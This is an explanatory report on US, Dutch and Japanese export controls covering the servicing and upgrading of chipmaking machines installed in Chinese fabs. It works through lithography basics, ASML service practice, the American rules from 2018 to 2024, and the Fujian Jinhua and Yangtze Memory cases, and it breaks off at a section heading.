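# Export controls on servicing and upgrading chipmaking machines already installed abroad

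## How chipmaking machines are serviced, upgraded and controlled

Export controls on servicing restrict the spare parts, software, technical advice and engineers' visits that a machine needs after a foreign customer has installed it. Ordinary export controls apply earlier, when a company wants to ship the machine. Since 2018 the United States has used service controls against chip factories, most of them in China. The Netherlands and Japan, home to several of the largest toolmakers, have their own licensing systems. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2026, would press them to match American limits.

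Controls on servicing and upgrades are effective because chipmaking machines depend on their makers for as long as they run. A government may use that dependence to stop a factory, to freeze it at its current technology, or to slow its growth, and each aim calls for different restrictions. Cutting off all repairs will eventually stop a factory, while a factory that loses only upgrades can keep making the same chips for years.

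### What the machines do

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, thin discs that measure 300 mm across in modern plants. It builds each chip as a stack of patterned layers. For a typical layer, a deposition machine lays down a thin film of metal or insulator, and another machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine shines light through a photomask, a plate carrying that layer's pattern, and a lens shrinks the image onto the wafer. Developing the resist uncovers parts of the film, which an etching machine removes. Inspection machines measure the result and look for defects, and cleaning machines wash off residue. The wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times.

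A fab needs all of these machines at once. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026), an analysis by a market research firm, argues that restrictions on one category may not halt existing lines immediately, but can delay expansion and limit what the fab can upgrade. Lithography gets most of the attention because it decides how small the features can be and how accurately they land. The size limit follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

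CD = k1 × λ / NA

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print, CD, equals k1 × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the lens collects. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The most advanced lithography machines that Chinese-owned fabs have been able to buy are immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners. They use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, and a film of water between the lens and the wafer allows an NA of 1.35. With k1 at 0.25, the smallest line is about 36 nm wide, and the tightest pitch, the distance from one line to the next, is about 72 nm.

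That is too coarse for advanced chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* gives the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's tightest metal wiring pitch as 64 nm at its 16 nm process node, 40 nm at 7 nm and 28 nm at 5 nm. (A process node is a generation of chip technology, and its number is a label, not a measured size.) Fabs without a better scanner reach these pitches with multiple patterning, which builds one fine layer through several printing or etching steps. In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the scanner prints lines at four times the pitch the fab wants. A deposition machine coats the sides of each line, and an etching machine removes the line itself, leaving two thin walls. The fab then repeats these steps on the walls. Lines printed 112 nm apart end up 28 nm apart, and the scanner has to reach a k1 of only 0.39.

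Immersion scanners handle the 28 nm node comfortably, and multiple patterning can extend them to the 7 nm class, but at high cost and with a real risk to yield, the share of chips that work, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking*. Each extra step is another chance to spoil the wafer. Overlay, the error in aligning one printed layer with the layer beneath, also matters more with multiple patterning. If a layer lands a few nanometers off, a wire can miss its contact. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, cut overlay from 3 nm on the NXT:1950i to 1 nm on the NXT:2050i, while raising output from 175 to 295 wafers an hour (Raaijmakers, 2021).

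AI is one of the uses that create the most demand for smaller transistors, since a processor with more and smaller transistors can do more calculation for the same power. TSMC makes Nvidia's high-performance chips with EUV scanners, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026). These machines use extreme ultraviolet light, whose wavelength is less than a tenth that of the light used in older scanners. The Netherlands prohibits ASML from exporting them to China, according to TrendForce. China therefore makes its advanced chips with older equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* attributes every advanced chip the country now makes to its installed base of ASML machines, the ones already in its fabs, whose upkeep is in dispute.

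### The service life of one scanner

An immersion scanner reaches the fab in modules, and the maker's engineers assemble it there. They connect power, gas and very pure water, align the stages and optics, and print test wafers until the machine meets its specification, which is called qualification. ASML's local branches do this work and also repair and maintain the machines and pass know-how to the customer, according to the company's job notice *Field Service Engineer* (2026). ASML's *Customer Support* reports over 10,000 support engineers for more than 5,000 lithography machines, or roughly two per machine.

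Once the scanner is running, the fab's own technicians operate it and handle many everyday faults. ASML trains customers' engineers at centers in the Netherlands and Taiwan to troubleshoot and maintain its products, and supplies manuals and software through an online portal, according to its *Customer support*. ASML's field engineers support the fab's staff. ASML's *Field Service Engineer Cymer*, a job notice for work on light sources, describes diagnosing trouble by telephone or at the customer's site, advising users on routine malfunctions, and carrying out repairs, retrofits and preventive maintenance. Another notice, ASML's *Field Service Engineer*, describes a job solving complex faults that first-line engineers could not, starting with workarounds the company already knows. ASML is more likely than a fab's staff to have seen a rare fault before, because it has thousands of machines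 in the field.

Wear is easiest to measure in the light source, a laser that sends electric discharges through a chamber of argon fluoride gas. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* describes a machine whose laser fires 6,000 pulses a second. The discharges use up the gas and wear the chamber, and the light slowly damages the optics around it. Cymer, the San Diego subsidiary of ASML that builds these lasers, measures their life in pulses. Cymer (2017) gave the service interval of its earlier immersion light sources as 30 billion pulses, which a busy fab reached in seven to eight months, and announced a new chamber that lasted 40 billion. Photonics Media (2020) reported that a newer model could run for a year between scheduled stops. Cymer replaces several worn parts during one stop so that the fab loses less production.

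Gas has to be refilled more often. Nikon Precision gave a maximum of 2 billion pulses between refills for an older light source, which would be about two weeks at the same rate of use.

Because chamber life is measured in pulses, a fab that ran the scanner less could put off the next chamber change roughly in proportion, though other parts age whether the laser fires or not. A laser firing without pause at 6 kHz would reach 30 billion pulses in 58 days, so an interval of seven to eight months between changes means it fires only about a quarter of the time.

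Those other parts include sensors, lens elements, pumps, the hood that holds the film of water in place, and the wafer stage, which carries the wafer beneath the lens and has to return to the same position within nanometers. They have no single replacement date. In *Lithography*, Lithos Graphien, the pen name of a writer with decades in the industry, says that ASML's immersion scanners can often run for months without maintenance and for much longer before they need a spare part. By ASML's account, a stopped machine can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute. The company keeps spares close to its customers and fills more than 99% of parts requests within 24 hours. Some repair work takes place in China. In a 2025 report carried by SemiWiki, ASML denied building a new maintenance center in Beijing and said it was expanding its existing one.

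Much of the diagnosis happens remotely. By 2007, Cymer was selling round-the-clock remote monitoring of its lasers, with tuning and maintenance by its own certified engineers (Photonics Media, 2007). ASML uses predictive diagnostics to schedule work before a part fails. Software can also change how a machine performs. Lithos Graphien credits many of ASML's overlay gains to software, such as a new correction algorithm or a way of taking more measurements. He suggests that ASML could use a remote update to make a scanner less accurate and bring it back under an export limit. A reader replied that Chinese engineers could undo such a change.

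Servicing also gives the maker information about its machines. @lithos_graphein (2026), apparently the same writer, claims in *Lithography War* that the scanners produce machine data which even the fabs running them cannot see, and which ASML uses to develop its tools. According to a Chinese news site (王, 2026, *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*), ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said at a public event in November 2026 that maintenance is how the company knows the true condition of its machines, and that if it left, someone else would service them under another brand. That prediction calls for caution, because he was arguing against a ban that would cost ASML business. His point about information is easier to accept, because ASML advertises the same monitoring to its customers as a benefit.

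Independent firms already do some of this work. Chinese fabs have obtained wafer stages, optical elements and sensors through third-party suppliers and engineers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. How well such firms can replace the maker is disputed. TrendForce doubts that they can fully replace it on high-end machines, which combine precision components with proprietary software and process settings.

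Other chipmaking machines are serviced in much the same way as lithography machines. ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition machines, offers a similar package of installation, preventive maintenance, refurbishment and upgrades, according to its *Global Services & Spares*. Machines also need servicing well beyond their first few years. ASML's annual report, cited in DatacenterDynamics' *ASML plans new reuse and repair center in Beijing* (2025), showed that 95% of the systems the company had sold over three decades were still in use.

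### Repair, upgrade and expansion

Servicing, in the strict sense, keeps a machine running to its original specification. A field upgrade adds hardware or software that makes an installed machine faster or more precise than that specification. Capacity expansion raises the number of wafers a fab can process, usually by adding machines. A government that wants to keep a fab at its current capability without shutting it down has to allow servicing and forbid upgrades, so it needs a rule that distinguishes the two.

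American export law has long distinguished repairs from upgrades in a provision that lets exporters ship certain replacement parts without a separate license. Under eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, servicing means inspection, testing, calibration or repair, including overhaul. A part counts as a replacement only if it replaces another one-for-one and does not improve the machine's basic design characteristics, "e.g., as to accuracy, capability, performance or productivity". The old part must be destroyed or returned to the supplier, and the exporter may not send extra parts to be stockpiled abroad. The exception does not override stricter rules for particular fabs.

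Some changes to installed machines are clearly upgrades rather than maintenance. In July 2011 ASML (2011) announced a hardware and software package for its NXT:1950i scanner that raised output from 175 to 200 wafers an hour, on wafers with 125 exposures each, and offered it for machines already in the field. Semiconductor Digest reported that the package included a faster measuring cycle, a stiffer positioning module and a new immersion hood. Four years later ASML brought out the NXT:1980Di, with an overlay of 1.2 nm and an output of 275 wafers an hour. ASML (2015) said that a field upgrade could bring every machine of the previous model, the NXT:1970Ci, to the same performance. According to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*, the company's upgrade packages can now bring any machine in the NXT family up to the latest technology.

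The model name on a scanner is therefore a poor guide to what the machine can do. A license that permits the sale of an older model limits that machine's performance only until someone upgrades it.

Upgrading a fab's existing machines can add as much capacity as buying another one. Seven NXT:1950i scanners with the 2011 package gain 25 wafers an hour each, or 175 in all, which equals the output of an eighth machine without the package. If a government blocked the purchase of the eighth scanner but allowed the upgrade, the fab could still add the same lithography capacity. A company can also expand an advanced fab without buying or upgrading anything, by moving machines from one of its older plants. ASML sells a relocation service that can include an upgrade in the same project.

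When a part fails, it is harder to decide whether the new part counts as a replacement if it is better than the original. *How to use License Exception RPL*, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, gives the example of a pump. A new part that raises the flow from 20 to 22 cubic meters an hour counts as a replacement if the pump's original design tolerance allowed for 22. A part that raises the flow to 60 does not, and neither does one that lets a seawater pump handle sulfuric acid.

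Cymer's longer-lived chamber is harder to classify than any of these pumps. Chambers wear out, so replacing one is ordinary maintenance. The new design lasts for 40 billion pulses instead of 30 billion, so over 120 billion pulses the fab stops three times instead of four to replace the chamber. It does not make the scanner print finer lines, align them better or expose wafers faster. But Cymer sold it as a productivity package, and an engineering manager at Toshiba Memory, which had tested it, expected it to raise the factory's output. Productivity is one of the four characteristics named in the American rule, so the chamber counts as an upgrade if the rule is read literally.

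The BIS guidance leads to the opposite conclusion. It defines improvement by the criteria that the control list uses for each type of equipment. For scanners, as Lithos Graphien observed around 2024, the Commerce Department had restricted overlay but not throughput. On that reading, a chamber that affects only running time is not an improvement. The same reasoning would seem to allow the 2011 speed package, which was clearly not a repair. BIS wrote the guidance with pumps and valves in mind, and may not intend the reasoning to extend that far. Still, which of the two texts applies makes a large difference to a fab that wants to produce more wafers rather than print finer features. It is also unclear what a supplier should do once it has stopped making the old version of a part, since refusing to supply the new one would gradually shut machines down rather than freeze their capability.

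### Four legal routes to restricting service

Repairing a chipmaking machine requires a part or some knowledge, a person to do the work, and a fab to do it in. Governments have created legal controls based on each of these, and the United States has added one that covers goods made in other countries.

**Parts, software and technical data.** The government lists the items it wants to control, and anyone exporting a listed item needs a license. The lists cover information as well as objects. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, which reproduces the American legal text, defines technology to include information necessary for installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing an item. The information can take any form, from a manual to a conversation, so advice given over the telephone can be an export.

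How much advice the law controls depends on the wording of each entry on the American control list. Many entries control technology for the "use" of an item. *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a set of answers from BIS, explains that information counts as "use" technology only if it covers all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Instructions for a single repair would normally not meet that test, but they would be controlled under an entry that names repair on its own.

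A US-person control restricts how US citizens, permanent residents and companies may help a foreign fab, wherever the goods come from. An American engineer working for a Dutch firm may need a license to repair a Dutch machine in China, while a Dutch colleague doing the same work does not.

**Named users and uses.** A government can require suppliers to get a license before sending certain goods to a named organization, as the United States does with its Entity List. It can also require a license for goods that support a particular activity at any fab, such as making chips beyond a certain level of technology. Lists of names miss sister companies and new plants, and TrendForce describes how Chinese groups could buy equipment through unlisted fabs and then move it internally. To apply rules about use, the government has to know what a fab makes. When the first Dutch and Japanese restrictions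 were being negotiated, SemiAnalysis argued that Western governments did not know which process nodes China's existing scanners were being used for.

The United States claims authority over some products that never enter the country. Its export rules cover a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value (the de minimis threshold), or if American technology, software or equipment was used to make it (a foreign direct product rule).

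The dispute over ASML's machines shows why the last route causes so much friction. ASML maintained that its systems contained little American technology and that it could keep shipping everything except EUV scanners to China. SemiAnalysis replied that the light source comes from Cymer's engineers in San Diego, and that the US government had the means to impose controls but had chosen diplomacy.

A single service call can involve all four routes or almost none. Suppose the light-source chamber wears out on a Dutch scanner in a Chinese fab. If Cymer ships a new chamber from California, American law applies to the part, and if an American fits it, possibly to the work as well. If the fab is on the Entity List, the supplier may need a license for a part that it could send to an unlisted fab without one. If instead the wafer stage fails at a fab on no American list, and a Dutch engineer brings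 a replacement built in the Netherlands, American law could cover the stage only through its claim over foreign-made goods, and might not cover the engineer's labor at all. The Dutch government could restrict the visit under its own law, but as of April 2026 it still allowed servicing that American rules forbade, according to *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026).

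## Fujian Jinhua: American engineers leave a new fab in 2018

In October 2018 Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit, a state-owned Chinese memory maker, was months away from mass production at a new fab in the southeastern coastal city of Jinjiang. The United States put the company on the Entity List on October 30, and engineers from its American equipment suppliers left within days. By January 2019, people close to the project expected production to stop. That winter Jinhua also lost its supply of new machines, its imported materials and its source of manufacturing know-how. These losses had different causes and effects, so the collapse does not prove that a government can stop a factory by withdrawing service alone.

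### A memory maker without a process

Chinese government bodies founded Jinhua in February 2016 with $5.65 billion in funding, according to the US Department of Justice's indictment in the later criminal case, *United States of America v. United Microelectronics Corporation, et al* (2018). Jinhua's only purpose was to make dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of computers and phones. A few companies in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan guarded the technology closely.

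Jinhua had money but no manufacturing process, the full sequence of steps and machine settings that turns a blank wafer into working chips. Buying the machines for a fab does not provide one. Jinhua therefore made an agreement with United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). UMC would develop the DRAM process, Jinhua would build the fab and mass-produce the chips, and the two would own the technology jointly. Jinhua was to provide $300 million for development equipment and pay UMC another $400 million as the work progressed.

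UMC (2018) described the process as 32 nm DRAM technology that was already a few generations old when the project began. The team developing it had close to 300 people at times.

Micron, the only American DRAM maker, believed that much of the process was its own. It sued in California, alleging that UMC had hired away employees who brought Micron's intellectual property with them, according to The Register's *Micron's Chinese DRAM antagonist hit with US export boycott* (2018). UMC sued in China, where a court in Fuzhou issued an order against Micron in July 2018. That September, a US grand jury indicted UMC, Jinhua and three former employees of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary. The indictment accused one of the three of downloading more than 900 confidential files before leaving for UMC. Another, Chen Zhengkun, had been the subsidiary's president. He then ran UMC's DRAM project and became president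 of Jinhua in February 2017. UMC denied the charges, saying that its memory cell had a different layout from Micron's and that fewer than 10% of the team had ever worked at Micron.

### The listing and the departures

The Entity List designation came a month after the indictment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) required suppliers to get a license before sending Jinhua anything subject to American export rules, and officials would presume denial. It also removed all license exceptions, including the one for one-for-one replacement parts, so even an identical spare for a broken pump needed a license that the bureau would probably refuse. Only goods already on their way to port were exempt.

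The US Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018) described the rule as covering commodities, software and technology. The rule did not mention service visits, but technology includes technical advice, and an engineer who could not supply parts, software or advice would have had little left to do in the fab.

The department said it listed Jinhua because the company was "nearing completion of substantial production capacity", which threatened the long-term viability of American companies that supplied memory for military systems. Freezing Jinhua at 32 nm would not have addressed this concern about volume, since a fab making tens of thousands of wafers of older chips a month would still have competed with Micron. Of the three possible aims, stopping the factory best fits the listing.

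Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018) describes the fab in those weeks in detail, relying largely on unnamed people familiar with it. Jinhua had about 1,000 employees and a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month. It was within months of a deadline to begin full-scale production of about 60,000. Engineers from ASML and from KLA-Tencor (now KLA), an American maker of inspection machines, were on the factory floor advising Jinhua's staff on how to use the two companies' equipment.

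Staff from Applied Materials, an American maker of deposition and other chipmaking machines, left on the day the United States announced the ban. KLA and Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines, also recalled their engineers. ASML's team followed within days, abandoning work on a second production line. Equipment deliveries stopped. Many Jinhua employees found out only after the engineers had gone.

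ASML's exit is harder to explain than the other companies', because ASML is Dutch and the rule covered only items subject to American law. ASML declined to comment on individual customers. Its scanners use light sources built in San Diego, so it may have concluded that it could not finish the installation without parts or information that needed an American license.

### How much of the fab was ready

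The pilot line's output was about 8% of the planned 60,000 wafers a month, but the share of machines that had arrived may have been higher. The Commerce Department thought the fab was close to substantial capacity, and Dai also described the plant as nearing completion in *China’s semiconductor catch-up efforts dealt blow by US sanction*. ASML had started work on the second line, so at least some of its equipment was probably on site. But Bloomberg found builders still working on unfinished areas of the main plant in November, and the land Jinhua had set aside for a second plant was empty.

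These accounts do not show how many machines Jinhua had received, installed and qualified, which makes it hard to judge how much the loss of service mattered. If most of the missing machines had never arrived, the ban on equipment was enough to block the expansion, but if they were half-assembled on the factory floor, the lack of installation engineers was the more immediate obstacle.

### Why production was expected to stop

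The pilot line kept running for about three months after the engineers left. In late January 2019, a Financial Times report republished by BusinessDay cited people familiar with the situation who expected Jinhua to stop production by March because of a shortage of imported materials. A fab uses up chemicals, gases and blank wafers every day, and skilled maintenance cannot replace them. One person who had helped set up the partnership with UMC said that Jinhua had made more progress in raising its yield than outsiders gave it credit for, but had "pretty much reached the end of the road".

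The March date was a forecast, and it is uncertain when the line stopped. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*, citing Business Korea, reported that Jinhua had already abandoned its DRAM effort and attributed this to UMC's decision to dissolve the development team.

Worn-out machines are an unlikely cause on either account, because the machines were nearly new. Even in a busy fab, a scanner's light-source chamber fitted in September 2018 would have lasted until April or May 2019. The Fab's *Fujian Jinhua*, a chapter of an unsigned online book, says the installed equipment was drifting out of calibration by early November, but cites no source. Some drift is plausible in a new fab without expert help, but it did not stop the pilot line.

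Losing UMC was probably more serious for Jinhua than losing routine maintenance. UMC suspended its research for Jinhua on October 31, the day after the listing took effect. It later idled the project's equipment at its own fab in Tainan and took a charge of NT$700 million, about $23 million, as Wang (2019) reported in *UMC posts first loss in decade*.

Accounts differ on how many UMC employees left Jinjiang itself. In November a UMC spokesman told Bloomberg that only a small number of its employees had gone to work with Jinhua. The Financial Times reported that UMC had originally sent about 300 engineers and that more than 200 had returned home by late January. In *UMC backs away from China DRAM venture*, Clarke relayed a report that UMC was moving about 140 of 300 engineers off the project. These figures may count different groups, since UMC gave nearly the same number for its whole development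 team. By any press count, Jinhua was losing much of the group that knew how to run its process.

These engineers left only partly because of export controls. Two of them told the Financial Times that some colleagues went home as soon as the criminal charges became public in early November, and that most of the others followed over the next two months on UMC's advice. An American official attributed the departures to the indictments and the engineers' fear of legal trouble. A service ban without a prosecution might not have had the same effect on Taiwanese staff.

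From the end of April 2019, Jinhua advertised for DRAM researchers and required, among other things, ten or more years as an engineer at Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, the two large Korean memory makers, according to ETNews (2019). This suggests that Jinhua lacked people who could develop a memory process, which is a different skill from maintaining an etching machine.

The pilot line would probably have stopped on much the same schedule even without the loss of service. If the United States had let the toolmakers' engineers stay but had blocked all goods, and UMC had still pulled out, Jinhua would have run short of materials at about the same time and received no more American machines.

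Under a ban on service alone, the pilot line could probably have kept running past March, with materials still arriving and UMC's engineers still at work. The second line would have been in trouble, because Jinhua would have had to find other people who could install and qualify the machines. Losing service could therefore explain a long delay in expanding from 5,000 wafers a month to 60,000, but not the expected shutdown of the line that was already running. This conclusion relies heavily on one newspaper's account of the materials shortage, but it is supported by the fact that the pilot line was still running in January.

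### Acquittal and a possible revival

UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. According to the US Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*, UMC admitted that an employee used a file containing Micron's trade secrets to adjust UMC's design rules for the memory. UMC also agreed to help prosecute Jinhua.

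In February 2024, after a non-jury trial in San Francisco, Judge Maxine Chesney found Jinhua not guilty. Bloomberg reported that she concluded prosecutors had not proved the company misappropriated Micron's data. By then Jinhua had been on the Entity List for more than five years.

The acquittal did not automatically remove the company from the list, because listing requires much less proof than a conviction. A committee of officials from several departments needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy interests. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. A government can therefore cut off a fab's suppliers because of an accusation and continue to do so after a court has rejected that accusation.

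The evidence that Jinhua has since returned to DRAM production is weak. Around the start of 2026, a user called PopularScience claimed in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, an online forum thread, that the company was mass-producing its own 19 nm DRAM with yields in line with the industry and planned to expand during the year. The post gave no visible source. The Fab also mentions modest 19 nm output, on Chinese and other non-American equipment, also without a source. Flanders-China's 2026 newsletter item *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT only one to achieve mass production* suggests that Jinhua has not reached mass production, since CXMT is a different company.

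The claim about equipment is at least consistent with what Jinhua was doing in 2018. Naura, a toolmaker in Beijing, was still shipping products to the fab that November, and Jinhua was looking for machines in Japan and South Korea. If the forum post is right, the American measures delayed mass production by up to seven years but did not prevent it, and the company eventually moved to a finer process than the one it had lost. It would still be unclear whether that production used the American machines installed before the ban, or who was maintaining them.

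### New fabs and mature fabs

The Fab concludes from the case that American export controls could "put a billion-dollar fab into a coma in seventy-two hours". The timing is wrong, since the pilot line was still working three months later. The larger problem is that Jinhua was still starting up, when a fab depends on outside engineers more than at any later stage.

After the machines in a new fab are installed, engineers still have to get them working together, because each step in making a chip depends on the ones before it. If a deposition machine lays down a film that is slightly too thick, the etching machine needs more time to cut through it, which may damage the layer beneath. Two machines of the same model also behave a little differently, so engineers have to adjust them until a wafer comes out the same from either one. Many early chips fail, and the staff must work out whether the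 fault lies in a machine, a material or the design of the process. Jinhua's staff had been together for just over two years, so they needed the toolmakers' wider experience more than an established team would have.

A mature fab has already solved most of these problems. Its machines meet their specifications, its staff have recorded settings that work, and its technicians have repaired the common faults many times. It may have spare parts in stock, and it has more machines of each type. If a fab has ten similar etching machines and one breaks, it loses about a tenth of its capacity at that step, and it can use parts from the broken machine to keep the other nine running. A pilot line may have only one machine for a given step, and if that machine breaks, the whole line stops.

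Jinhua is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to an established factory. Yangtze Memory was already producing in volume when American toolmakers began withdrawing staff from Chinese plants in October 2022, as Han and Ke reported in *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants*.

When a mature fab adds a production line or moves to a new process node, it has to install and qualify machines and tune a process again. For that work, it depends on outside engineers almost as much as Jinhua did. A ban on service is therefore likely to slow expansion and new technology first, and to reduce existing output only later, as parts wear out and stocks run down.

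## Yangtze Memory: the American rules from 2022 to 2024

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a state-backed chipmaker in Wuhan, is a better test than Jinhua of whether an established fab can keep running and improving after American toolmakers stop servicing its machines. In mid-2026 it supplied about a seventh of the world's flash memory, so the American rules did not stop it, though it is harder to say how much they delayed it.

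YMTC makes NAND flash, the memory that keeps data in phones, laptops and data-center drives when the power is off. To make modern NAND, which stacks its memory cells, a fab deposits a hundred or more pairs of thin films, etches narrow holes through the whole stack, and builds cells along the walls of each hole. NAND makers fit more data on a chip mainly by adding layers, so they rely less than processor makers on the finest lithography and more on deposition and etching. The American companies Lam Research and Applied Materials are leading suppliers of deposition and etching machines, so losing American service ought to seriously disrupt a NAND fab.

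### Which service work needed a license from October 2022

The rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on October 7, 2022 applied to fabs in China whose chips met certain technology thresholds. According to a BIS summary, the threshold for logic chips, such as processors, was 16 or 14 nm with non-planar transistors, which rise out of the wafer's surface. For DRAM it was a half-pitch of 18 nm, and for NAND it was 128 layers, which Yangtze Memory had already reached.

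BIS applied these thresholds to whole buildings. If a building produced 128-layer chips, a pump for an older 64-layer line there also needed a license. The rules treated repairs and upgrades alike in advanced buildings and did not restrict most work in older fabs. For YMTC's existing lines, they were therefore closer to an attempt to stop production than to a freeze.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted parts through an end-use control. A supplier needed a license for any item under American jurisdiction, even an ordinary screw, if it knew the item would help develop or make chips in a building that produced advanced ones. No license exceptions applied, so suppliers lost the exception for one-for-one replacement parts. Officials would presume denial for Chinese-owned fabs and review applications for foreign-owned fabs case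 by case. A supplier that could not find out what a fab made still needed a license for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology.

The end-use control did not cover a Japanese part for a Japanese machine, so BIS added a US-person control. From October 12, Americans needed a license to ship such foreign items to an advanced fab, service them there, or help arrange either. BIS relied on an existing power to stop Americans from supporting foreign weapons programs, which usually applied only when people knew their work would contribute to weapons. BIS argued that China mixes civilian and military industry so thoroughly that a supplier often cannot tell whether its work does, and it informed all Americans that helping to make advanced chips in China might count as support. One company or trade group later objected that no allied government had told its own citizens anything similar.

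The two controls together also limited engineers who were not American, because American parts needed a license no matter who installed them. A Chinese engineer working for Lam Research on a Lam machine was not a US person, but the spare parts, software and technical data for the job were largely American and fell under the end-use control. An American manager who approved a shipment counted as facilitating it. BIS later explained that clerical staff who processed the order or sent the invoice did not, nor did lawyers who advised on the rules.

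BIS estimated that its controls on fabs and toolmaking would produce about 25 license applications a year, and that the main US-person provision would produce another five. A license can last four years and cover repeated shipments, so a few applications could cover a lot of work. Still, the estimate suggests that the agency expected most suppliers to leave advanced Chinese fabs rather than apply for licenses to stay.

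### The revision of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) made the US-person control much narrower and left the control on parts largely in place. From November 17, 2023, the US-person control no longer applied to individual Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or in a list of allied countries, as long as no Chinese company held a majority stake. It still applied to Americans employed by YMTC itself. BIS said it wanted to remove a reason for companies not to employ Americans. An American at ASML could again repair a Dutch scanner at YMTC with Dutch parts, if Dutch law allowed it. An American at Lam Research no longer needed a license for their own work on foreign goods, but still needed one to bring Lam's parts or technical data.

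The revision also stated that servicing includes installation. A supplier could otherwise have argued that setting up a new machine was part of the sale. BIS excluded servicing at fabs that made only older chips, as well as packaging and testing steps that do not change a chip's level of technology.

BIS also clarified how its rules applied to spare parts. It had separately restricted exports that would help Chinese companies build their own chipmaking machines, and suppliers asked whether this restriction covered replacement parts. BIS answered that it did not if the machine was already finished and in operation. A fab making older chips could therefore keep buying ordinary American spares, but YMTC could not, because the end-use control on advanced fabs still applied.

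One commenter questioned the NAND threshold, since anyone can buy NAND on the open market. BIS replied that it had chosen 128 layers to separate easily obtained memory from memory that raised security concerns. This answer is weak because drives with more than 128 layers were already on sale to consumers. The original rule had a better justification, which was that the United States objected to China being able to make such chips itself.

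Other commenters warned that foreign toolmakers would redesign their machines to avoid American parts. BIS responded in part by deciding that it would now presume approval of applications under the end-use control if a foreign product outside American jurisdiction, such as a Chinese or Japanese substitute, did the same job. Applications to supply companies on the Entity List were still judged under the policy set in each company's entry.

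### Foreign-made parts and the rule of December 2024

By late 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that Chinese fabs were still buying machines made outside the United States with American technology, or with components that depended on it. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two foreign direct product rules. The first covered a list of advanced machines bound for anywhere in China. The second covered a broader range of equipment, including specially designed parts and accessories, but only when a company marked with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List was involved. The second rule matters more for maintenance because most service calls require a component rather than a new machine.

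A foreign-made item came under these rules if it was a direct product of certain American technology or software, or if a plant made it with major equipment derived from them. An item containing a component from such a plant was also covered. BIS considered American tools so common in chip factories that suppliers should presume any chip had passed through at least one. A controller board or electronic sensor containing even one chip would therefore normally be covered, though a rubber seal would not be covered on that ground.

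BIS also lowered the de minimis threshold for American content to zero for machines and parts that were covered by the two new rules and contained an American-made chip.

The exemptions removed much of this reach. BIS generally exempted suppliers in listed countries that could control chipmaking equipment under their own laws, including the Netherlands and Japan. As a result, the same part could need an American license or not, depending on which country it shipped from and where the supplier's parent company was based.

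Suppose an etching machine at a fab marked with Footnote 5 needs a new controller board. The board contains a chip and was designed for that machine, but it is not in the small category of items that BIS controls even when they come from most exempt suppliers. In the Dutch and Malaysian cases, the board is made locally and has too little American content to fall under the ordinary de minimis rule.

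| Shipped from | Supplier | American license needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Any company | Yes | The board is under American jurisdiction and the fab is on the Entity List |
| Netherlands | Dutch company | No | The Netherlands is exempt, though Dutch law may require a license |
| Malaysia | Malaysian company, or the local plant of an American one | Yes | The chip brings the board under the rule, and neither Malaysia nor the parent's country is exempt |
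| Malaysia | Local plant of a Dutch company | Probably not | The parent company is based in an exempt country |

The last answer is only probable, because the rule's wording is ambiguous. The rule requires a supplier to get a license if it or its parent is headquartered outside the exempt countries. A Malaysian subsidiary could be said to have its own headquarters in Malaysia, although BIS seems to have intended the parent's location to decide the matter. In all four cases, an American-made board would remain subject to American rules even if it were sent through the Netherlands.

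In the same example, a fab on the Entity List without the Footnote 5 mark would still lose the board from the United States, but could buy the Malaysian one without an American license. If the fab had the mark, an American company could not avoid the rule by supplying the board from its own factory in Malaysia, but a Dutch competitor could still supply one from the Netherlands.

BIS added a set of warning signs that suppliers must resolve before going ahead with a job, and several concern service. A supplier should be suspicious if a customer asks it to maintain a machine that someone else has modified for more advanced work. It should also investigate a new customer that wants service originally designed for a company now on the Entity List. A fab making older chips raises a warning if its building is connected to one that makes advanced chips, since wafers could pass between them.

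BIS also created an exception for a listed fab that was not making advanced chips, and at first only one company qualified. Suppliers could use it to send older types of equipment, but not to install or maintain the restricted advanced machines that the fab already owned. The fab could keep producing older chips, subject to reports and checks, but without American support for its advanced machines, which is closer to a freeze than the 2022 rules were.

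### The suppliers' withdrawal and the Entity List

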